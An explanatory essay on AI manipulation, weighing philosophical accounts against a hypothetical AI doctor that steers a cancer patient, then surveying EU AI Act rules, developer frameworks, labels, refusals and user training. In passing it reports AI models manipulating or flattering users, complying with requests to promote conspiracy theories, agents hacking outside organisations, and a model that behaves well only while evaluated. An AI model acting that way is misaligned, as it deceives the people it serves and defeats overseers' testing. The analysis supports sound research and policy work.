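Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. An influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. On this account, the doctor manipulated Martin, because although he knows that it favours surgery, he doesn't know why it called in the evening or why it mentioned his granddaughter first.

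Susser and colleagues think that even well-meant manipulation does some harm, because it stops people from understanding their own choices. They imagine someone whose lifelong bad habit suddenly disappears, leaving him pleased but confused and suspicious. They accept that a greater benefit can justify the harm, as when manipulation is the only way to save someone in immediate danger. That justification is weaker in Martin's case because, although his illness is serious, he has time to hear an explanation.

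Klenk (2021) argues in *(Online) manipulation* that manipulation need not be hidden and is often obvious, as with a guilt trip. In a medical example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a doctor makes it clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and he takes it to stay on good terms with her. Klenk adds that if manipulation had to stay hidden to count, someone who saw through it by luck would never have been its target, and people who failed to see through it would seem partly responsible.

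The philosopher Robert Noggle looks instead at the state of mind the influence produces. In his view, a belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters most. A manipulator tries to make people fall short of these standards. In a 2025 version of this account, he describes manipulation more generally as getting someone to make a mistake, which includes giving in to pressure against their better judgement.

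The AI doctor is easier to defend on Noggle's account. If his father's death makes Martin overestimate the danger of an operation, calming him corrects a mistake. His granddaughter is a good reason to want to live, so thinking about her isn't a mistake. The doctor would manipulate him only if it brought her up so insistently that he stopped giving proper weight to losing his voice. One difficulty for this account, raised in the encyclopedia, is that people often experience manipulation as a violation, which seems worse than being led into an error.

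On Klenk's own account, someone manipulates you if they want you to do something and choose their method without caring whether it shows you any reasons to do it. He originally called this carelessness, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he explains that he now prefers "indifference" because "careless" suggested laziness, and many manipulators plan with great care. A kind persuader can be indifferent in this sense. Parents, for example, often have good reasons for what they want a small child to do, but use whatever method works.

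Martin's AI doctor chose its words to get his agreement. Some of them showed him a reason, but the doctor would have used a soothing tone of voice instead if that had worked better. That makes it manipulative on Klenk's account, however much it cares about him.

The three accounts can be compared by changing what the doctor does:

| What the doctor does | Hidden influence | Faulty state of mind | Indifference |
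|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the reasons, and how it chose what to say | No | No | No |
| Picks true points for their effect, without saying so | Yes | Perhaps not | Yes |
| Secretly exaggerates the danger of radiotherapy | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Klenk's account seems the most useful for AI, because developers can find out what a system's training rewards even when nobody can say what it intends. In 2021 he doubted that machines could aim to reveal reasons, since most couldn't understand cause and effect. Language models now discuss causes and reasons fluently, but one trained only to win agreement could still be indifferent to whether patients understood the reasons. The account also counts much ordinary selling as manipulative, which Klenk accepts because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. Calling the doctor manipulative therefore doesn't settle whether it should have let Martin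 choose the worse treatment.

### Making your own life

The philosopher Joseph Raz gives a reason to object to manipulation even when the outcome is good. His ideal of autonomy is that "people should make their own lives". This requires the ability to plan, a decent range of options, and independence, meaning freedom from coercion and manipulation by others. Cancer has narrowed Martin's options without subjecting him to anyone's will. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* argues that Raz's view is deeply relational, meaning that how other people treat someone is part of whether he is autonomous.

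Raz also thought autonomy is valuable only in pursuit of what is good, which might seem to excuse steering Martin away from a bad choice. The same chapter calls this claim too strong. Many people value making a decision themselves even if someone else would make it better. Susser and colleagues quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose his own furniture even though a decorator might do it better, and feels this more strongly about his career and how to live.

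Sarah Buss, another philosopher, replies that manipulation usually leaves the choice with the person. Martin, for example, weighed what he heard and agreed. Massimo Renzo answers that this is what makes manipulation objectionable, because the manipulator uses the person's own reasoning for an end the manipulator has chosen. That remains true when the end is Martin's health. Renzo's reply explains why a kind doctor can still wrong a patient, but the wrong may be small compared with a much better chance of living.

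### Power that nobody checks

These objections all concern what the doctor said to Martin, but the republican tradition in political philosophy (unrelated to the American party) is concerned with what the doctor could do. On this view, people lose freedom when they are subject to another's unchecked power, even if that power is never used against them. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) calls this freedom "independency", meaning that a person doesn't depend on someone else's will, though they needn't be self-sufficient. In an earlier example of his, a rider lets a horse go wherever it likes, but the horse isn't free because the rider can pull on the reins at any time.

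*Digital Domination* (2025) argues that AI already dominates its users in this sense, by subjecting them to arbitrary and unaccountable power. An AI doctor that could talk Martin into anything would have such power over him even when it left him alone. He would be free only as long as it meant well, and whoever controlled the software might be able to change that overnight.

Domination comes in degrees, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and the doctor's power would be less arbitrary if something forced it to serve Martin's interests. An ability to persuade people only of what is true would have such a limit built in, unlike an ability to persuade them of anything.

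### What a refusal is worth

The difference matters most when a well-meaning doctor is mistaken. Imagine two AI doctors with equal medical knowledge, each recommending surgery to 1,000 patients. The first persuades 98% of them, whether or not they need it. The second explains its reasons in a way that helps patients notice errors, and it persuades 90% of those who need surgery and 20% of those who don't.

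| Patients for whom surgery is wrong | Doctor | Wrongly accept surgery | Wrongly refuse it | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 1,000 | First | 49 | 19 | 68 |
| 50 of 1,000 | Second | 10 | 95 | 105 |
| 200 of 1,000 | First | 196 | 16 | 212 |
| 200 of 1,000 | Second | 40 | 80 | 120 |

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and w is the share of patients for whom the advice is wrong, the doctors do equally well when:

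0.98w + 0.02(1 − w) = 0.20w + 0.10(1 − w)

This gives w ≈ 0.093. Patients are better off with the doctor they can resist if the advice is wrong more than about 9% of the time, and with the one they can't resist if it is wrong less often. The figures are invented, but they show that patients' own judgement helps protect them from a fallible doctor's mistakes and may harm them when the doctor is excellent. Anyone who still objects to an excellent doctor whom patients can't resist must value autonomy for its own sake.

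Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein writes that supporters of nudges think someone who rejects one may well have good reasons, since people often know best how to live their own lives. Refusals can therefore be evidence that a policy is wrong for some people. If almost nobody can refuse, that evidence is lost, and a nudge becomes hard to distinguish from an order.

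Current models fall between the two doctors. In the quiz experiment described earlier, people chose the answer Claude argued for 82% of the time when it was right and 45% of the time when it was wrong, so their judgement protected them from some of its wrong answers but not all.

### Can honest argument undermine autonomy?

Suppose the doctor stops using tricks and offers only good reasons. Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful rational persuasion online*, argue that this can still wrong the listener, partly because of timing. If the doctor presents a complete case for surgery a minute after telling Martin that he has cancer, he may never work out what he thinks.

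Tsai (2014) argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* that giving reasons is paternalistic when the speaker distrusts the listener's ability to decide, shows that distrust, and intrudes on a decision that belongs to the listener. Davis (2017) agrees in a reply, *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, that such persuasion can be wrong, but thinks it is wrong because it goes against the person's will. Davis's view gives the doctor clearer guidance. If Martin asks for the doctor's frank opinion, it can argue for surgery as well as it can. If he asks to be left alone until Monday, even an excellent argument on Saturday is an intrusion.

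Silence isn't automatically more respectful, though. Galley (2026), writing about moral persuasion in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, holds that offering people reasons is an essential way of recognising that they can reason. A doctor that withheld its opinion for fear of influencing Martin would treat him as too fragile to hear it.

Hearing only one side is a more serious problem. The doctor might tell singers about patients who learned to speak again, and grandparents about years with their grandchildren. Mitchell argues elsewhere that choosing who sees which arguments can mislead an audience even when the persuasion is entirely rational. Martin can judge only the reasons he hears, not those the doctor keeps for other patients.

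In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, McKenna doubts that it is irrational to change one's mind because an AI gave a good argument, since that is just responding to evidence. Most people can't check the evidence behind an argument, whether it comes from a person or an AI, so they have to judge whether the source is trustworthy. McKenna is more worried about scale, because only a few companies can build the most capable models, and they could come to decide which arguments most people hear. If millions of patients have the same AI doctor, Martin's friends may give him the same case for surgery that the AI did, because they heard it from the AI too.

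Speed is easier to deal with. As the contests with human experts showed, an AI can make claims much faster than a listener can check them, but this does little harm if the listener can take his time checking. Martin could take a transcript home, show it to a friend who is a nurse, and come back with questions. If he has to answer before the end of the call, he loses that protection, even if every claim is true.

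### Deferring to an expert

People often follow expert advice without giving up their autonomy. Martin doesn't understand how an anaesthetic works, and he doesn't need to. McKenna points out that people have much of their knowledge only because they depend on others. If people can let a human specialist settle a medical question and still run their own lives, it is hard to see why they couldn't do the same with a better-informed AI.

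This is a strong reply, but it defends deference, whereas the doctor steered Martin without his knowledge. When Martin says "I don't follow the statistics, but I trust you", he knows he is relying on the doctor's judgment and can later change his mind about doing so. When the doctor arranges a conversation so that surgery feels like Martin's own idea, he relies on that judgment just as much without knowing it. A plain recommendation can therefore leave him more autonomous than a brilliant argument he can't assess.

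It is reasonable for a person to defer to an expert when they have evidence of the expert's reliability besides how convincing the expert sounds. For an AI doctor, that evidence might be how its past patients fared compared with similar patients elsewhere. Martin also needs to know who the doctor works for and to be able to consult someone who might disagree. Another copy of the same model would be nearly useless for a second opinion, because it would probably make the same mistakes.

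Expertise must also be able to answer the question. Doctors can estimate how many patients survive each treatment, but they can't use medicine to determine how many years of life a voice is worth. If Martin lets the AI settle that too, he has handed over much more than a medical question. He might sensibly choose to, as people sometimes let a spouse decide for them, but the doctor shouldn't include that judgment with the survival figures without telling him.

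In *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas*, Queloz (2025) warns that even good advice from a personalised AI may turn injustices in society into challenges for individuals to overcome. If Martin fears surgery because he would lose his job while recovering, a caring AI might help him to be brave when the fault lies with his employer. Queloz would give priority to avoiding domination and keep the norms that such advisers follow open to public challenge.

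### Which preferences count?

So far, surgery has been better for Martin by assumption. But how good a treatment is for him depends partly on what he cares about, and the doctor may change that. Suppose that after several evenings of talking about his granddaughter, singing matters less to him and watching her grow up matters more. He might score the treatments out of ten like this:

| | By his earlier preferences | By his later preferences |
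|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 5 | 8 |
| Radiotherapy | 6 | 4 |

By his earlier preferences, the doctor talked him out of the better treatment. By his later ones, it did him a great favour.

There is a case for judging the persuasion by Martin's later preferences, since the later Martin has to live with the result, but this lets the persuader shape the standard by which it is judged. If the doctor had spent those evenings playing him recordings of his best concerts, singing might have come to matter even more to him, and he might have ended up scoring radiotherapy at 9. Judged by those later preferences, that persuasion would have been acceptable too.

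Using the earlier preferences prevents this, but it also rules out changes that most people welcome. Parents often come to care about things that would have bored them before they had children, and few think becoming a parent harmed their interests.

Sometimes a person seems to change their preferences when they have only corrected a factual mistake. Martin may expect to be miserable without his voice. If most people who have had the operation are not miserable, telling him so improves his prediction without changing his values. Much of what the doctor needs to do may be correcting mistakes like this.

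When someone's values change, how they changed seems to matter more than which set came later. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, autonomy concerns whether the desires that move a person are independent and authentic. Martin's new priorities look more like his own if they grew out of a long talk with someone who had the operation than if the doctor cultivated them to get his consent. The line between these cases isn't sharp, since the doctor might have arranged that talk too.

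It helps to ask before the change happens. The doctor could tell Martin that many patients come to care less about their voices, and ask whether he wants to explore that before deciding. People can also want help resisting a change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into staying away is supporting a choice she made herself, although helping her honestly would still be better.

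### Would he approve if he knew?

A natural test is whether Martin would endorse the influence if he knew how it worked. This follows closely from the account by Susser and colleagues, in which people must in principle be able to reflect on their reasons and accept them as their own, though they needn't examine every motive they act on. Martin might be happy to learn that the doctor mentioned his granddaughter because she matters to him, but much less happy to learn that it waited until evening because tired patients argue less.

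The experiment with sponsored books came close to this test, and most readers stood by their choice after learning which titles the chatbot had been promoting. But a reader can keep a book and still disapprove of how it was sold, just as Martin could be glad he had the operation and still resent the phone calls.

The test is even less reliable when the AI is very persuasive. An AI doctor that can talk 98% of patients into surgery can probably talk most of them into approving of its methods. Their approval means something only if someone else explains the methods, preferably before the doctor starts persuading them. Gratitude after surgery is poor evidence because it leaves out the patients who died.

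The test also doesn't address domination. Patients might approve of every conversation and still depend entirely on the AI's good will. A more revealing test would check whether the AI could have persuaded them just as easily if it had been wrong. Researchers could give volunteers invented medical cases, have the AI argue for the better treatment to half the volunteers and the worse one to the other half, and compare how many in each group agree. If the two figures were nearly the same, patients would have little protection if the AI made a mistake, even if it had never made one before.

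## Which rules and safeguards address manipulation, and do they work?

The European Union's AI Act bans AI manipulation only when it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The ban would probably not stop Martin's doctor, because the doctor steers him towards the better treatment.

Rules and safeguards have to deal with two threats. A fraudster or an unscrupulous bank, for example, might use a persuasive model to manipulate people, or a model might manipulate people to pursue an aim of its own. A measure that works well against the first threat may do nothing about the second.

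### What the AI Act bans

Article 5(1)(a) of the Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025 according to the Future of Life Institute, sets four conditions, and a practice is illegal only if it meets all of them:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
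4. The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A subliminal technique works below conscious awareness, such as an image flashed too quickly to notice. The first draft of the law covered only subliminal techniques. The European Parliament pressed to add the other two kinds to the ban, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Without that change, the ban would have missed nearly everything a chatbot does, since chatbots persuade with words people can read.

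The European Commission interprets the ban as also covering manipulation that nobody intended, although the word "purposefully" suggests that somebody must intend it. Its guidelines, which are non-binding and date from February 2025 (Pingen, 2025, *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*), apply the ban to a system that picked up manipulative techniques from its training data, or learned them because human raters approved of them. The simulated therapist that learned to encourage drug use in vulnerable users fits that description. But the guidelines exempt manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the provider took suitable precautions, and they usually exempt false statements that a model makes by mistake.

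Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or their social or economic situation. If Ruth lived in Dublin, this might protect her, because the guidelines mention deceptive investment schemes aimed at older people with reduced cognitive capacity. Loneliness doesn't count as a vulnerability here because anyone can be lonely, but the first ban may still cover a system that exploits it. A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

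### What the harm requirement leaves out

The Commission judges whether harm is significant by its severity, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts. It also says the effect on each individual must be material. If a shopping chatbot tricked a million customers into wasting €20 each, they would lose €20 million in total, but a regulator might find that none of them suffered significant harm.

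Here is how the ban might apply to some of the cases described earlier. These are judgements, and an authority would have to look at the facts of each case.

| Case | Banned technique? | Distorted decision? | Significant harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's adviser plays on her fear, and she loses most of her savings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, but the fund doubles | Yes | Yes | Only if a serious loss was likely |
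| A chatbot steers readers to sponsored books without telling them | Probably | Yes, for many | No |
| A companion app hints at a secret to delay a goodbye | Probably | Perhaps | Only if it leads to something worse, such as harmful dependence |
| Martin's doctor picks the words that tired patients resist least | Arguably | Yes | Probably not |

The guidelines describe a case much like Martin's, in which a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. The Commission considers this outside the ban because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefit is large. Yet the same guidelines cite protecting individual autonomy as a reason for the ban. In practice, the Act protects autonomy only when losing it leads to some other serious harm.

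There is a case for requiring significant harm, since most advertising tries to work on people's feelings and a fine of 7% of turnover would be disproportionate for a harmless advertisement. EU consumer law also applies, and it has no such threshold. Under it, even accurate information can be misleading if the seller presents it in a way that distorts the buyer's decision. The book chatbot and the €20 trick might both break that law.

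Developers testing a model before release can't wait to see whether it harms people, so Akbulut and colleagues argue that tests should also count process harm, which developers can observe in what the model writes. They add that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society. They also suggest, less convincingly, that frequent manipulative tactics might be a warning sign of harmful effects, but in their own policy experiments, using more tactics did not increase persuasion.

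### The code for the most powerful models

The Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks from the models' advanced capabilities. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives them one way to comply. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that sign the code must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

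The code, published by the European Commission (2025), defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. This covers a mass propaganda campaign, or an AI talking a general into a coup. It doesn't cover one bank misleading one customer, although it could cover a model that helped many banks mislead their customers. Unlike Article 5, the code lists persuasion itself as a means of distortion, alongside deception and personalised targeting.

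The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires each company to write a safety framework that divides the risk of manipulation into tiers, states which tiers are acceptable and lists the safeguards the company would add at each. The company must also estimate when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. But each company defines its own tiers, so it decides how manipulative a model has to be before the model needs stronger safeguards.

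The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ basic calculations. A common rule of thumb puts the number at six times the model's size (its parameters) times the amount of text it learned from (in tokens, or pieces of words). For Llama 3.1 8B, which learned from about 15 trillion tokens, that gives:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³

This is about a fourteenth of the threshold. Yet that model matched a version of GPT-4o when a predictor chose its replies, so a threshold based on computation doesn't reliably show how persuasive a model is. But Article 5 applies to AI systems of any size, including free ones that anyone can download.

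### Enforcement so far

The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order changes and fine developers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). It also enforces the manipulation ban when the same company provides both the chatbot and the underlying model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. National authorities handle most other systems (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

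Ruth's adviser would therefore probably fall to a national authority if the bank had built it on another company's model. The national half of the system is less developed. Member states had until August 2025 to name their authorities and contact points, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that by March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27. McNeil (2026) reports in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* that the AI Office is adding 38 people to monitor companies. The code's drafters had called for 100 staff in the office's safety unit alone.

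The first big test of these powers concerns hacking rather than manipulation. In October 2026, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. The Commission has asked for information about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research and testing before release. If they are right, the Act might also not cover a model that manipulated its developer's own staff during testing.

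The EU is adding other rules. In August 2026, ChatGPT became the first chatbot on the EU's list of digital services that face stricter scrutiny, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). In September, the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would stop chatbots open to children from simulating relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependence. The Act would also bar these chatbots, by default, from reusing what a child told them in earlier conversations, except for safety.

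Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* why Article 5 is a poor fit for such cases. An AI companion might tell a child that it missed her and will always be there. Neither message looks harmful, but months of them might lead her to rely on the companion instead of on people. Roeingh also notes that the proposal doesn't expressly address how developers train models, although training can produce this behaviour. The proposal wouldn't help lonely adults either.

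### What the developers do

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets thresholds at which a model could do severe harm without further safeguards. A model reaches the manipulation threshold if people could misuse it to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, in ways likely to cause severe harm. Google judged Gemini 3 Pro to be below this threshold.

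Google's manipulation results come from the method Akbulut and colleagues describe. It can measure how many people switch funds, but researchers can't ethically cause participants real harm, so they can't observe the severe harm the threshold is about. Someone has to judge what a 65% switching rate with imaginary money implies about such harm outside the experiment.

By contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, after tracking it there since 2023. It said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations.

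This is a reasonable way to deal with customers whom OpenAI can observe. Most of the harm from persuasion comes from how people use a model, and a company can close the account of someone running a propaganda campaign. But such measures come after release, so they don't show beforehand how persuasive a new model is. Ten days after the change, OpenAI released the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. A test of persuasive ability might have missed that problem too, because it would have measured how well the model could argue, not what it tended to do.

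Anthropic's scaling policy in 2025 had no threshold for persuasion either. The company relies more on training. In January 2026 it published a constitution describing how Claude should behave, which says Claude should influence people only by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument. It also says Claude should treat discomfort about revealing how it is influencing someone as a warning sign. This is close to asking whether Martin would approve if he knew. But a principle about Claude's own conduct doesn't necessarily stop it from arguing for other people's causes. Claude Opus 4.6 usually complied when researchers told it to promote conspiracy theories.

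All three companies signed the EU code in 2025, so they have agreed to assess harmful manipulation whether or not their own frameworks track it. How strictly they assess it will depend on the tiers they choose and on whether the AI Office challenges them.

### Labels

Since August 2026, EU law has required chatbots to tell people they are dealing with AI. One aim is to reduce deception and manipulation, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026).

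Experiments have found little evidence that labeling a message as AI-written makes it less persuasive. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 percentage points on average. About 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels didn't detectably change how much the messages persuaded people.

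The AI label that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested also made no difference. If people argue less with a machine, as Tomaino found, a label might even help the persuader. Showing people the chatbot's instructions worked much better. Ruth would find the notice "this adviser has been told to recommend the growth fund" far more useful than "this adviser is an AI".

Labels are more useful against impersonation. A grandmother who hears her grandson's voice asking for money would want to know that a computer produced it. But the fraudster would have to attach the label.

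### Refusals

A model can prevent harmful persuasion by refusing to argue for something harmful, as GPT-5.2 mostly did in the conspiracy experiments. But models vary greatly in how often they refuse. In 2025, researchers at FAR.AI, a safety research group, asked models to persuade simulated listeners of harmful claims and counted the attempts, whether or not they succeeded. Many models often tried, and prompts designed to get around their safeguards made some of them try more often.

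Refusals also depend on the request looking harmful. Asking a model to recommend a bank's growth fund is ordinary sales work, and a model that refused all such requests would be useless to honest businesses. Someone who downloads a model can also remove its refusals through further training, as Dalmiere and colleagues did.

A model that refuses requests to manipulate people could still manipulate them to pursue an aim of its own, because there would be no request to refuse. Training it never to manipulate anyone would cover this case, but only if the training still worked when manipulation would help the model achieve its aim.

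### Teaching people to recognise tactics

Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) made short videos explaining five manipulative techniques, including scapegoating, false dilemmas and emotionally loaded language. They tested the videos in six controlled experiments with 6,464 people, and then as YouTube advertisements with 22,632 people. The videos made people better at recognising the techniques. On YouTube, watching a video of less than two minutes improved recognition by about 5% on average.

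That is a decent gain for so little effort, but the test used short examples, not a conversation with a persuader who could respond. Such training may also make people more suspicious in general. A 2023 reanalysis of studies of similar training games found that players became more likely to call any news false, including true news, without getting better at telling true news from false.

The larger problem is that AI seems to persuade mainly by making many factual claims, not by using recognisable tricks. Learning to spot scapegoating doesn't help someone judge 37 plausible statements about tax policy. Teaching people when to stop, check a claim elsewhere and sleep on a decision would probably help more.

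People could also get help from an AI of their own. Liu and colleagues trained AI listeners to be harder to persuade without making them less capable in general, so that training could be useful if Ruth sent her own AI to deal with the bank's.

### Who has to cooperate

The two threats call for different measures, and many of those measures work only if the company that deploys the AI wants them to.

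| Safeguard | Against a person misusing a model | Against a model with its own aim | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI label | Little effect, except on impersonation | Little effect | Deployer |
| Showing the chatbot's instructions | Strong, if they are the real ones | Weak, because the aim isn't in them | Deployer |
| Refusing harmful requests | Strong until someone removes it | Weak, because there is no request | Developer, and anyone who can retrain the model |
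| Testing before release | Shows how much a misuser could do | Unreliable if the model recognises the test | Developer |
| Teaching people | Modest | Modest | Listener |
| A second AI | Could help check claims | Could help if it doesn't share the aim | Listener |

Instructing a model to be accurate and limiting it to human speed and length also made it less persuasive in experiments, but a deployer has to choose to do this, and Ruth's bank would lose sales if it did. Law helps most in cases like this, because a bank has an address, a licence and money to lose. A fraudster running a downloaded model has none of these, which leaves only measures on the listener's side and whatever banks and telephone companies can do to block payments and calls.

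If a model has its own aim, these safeguards may fail even when the deployer is willing to follow them. The Commission's guidelines describe a system that detects when it is under evaluation, behaves well until the evaluation ends, and then returns to its earlier behavior. Its developer could publish the instructions, pass every test and attach every label in good faith, and still not know the model's aim. To catch it, the developer would have to compare its responses to thousands of real users, which requires monitoring their conversations and would intrude somewhat on the privacy of people like Ruth.
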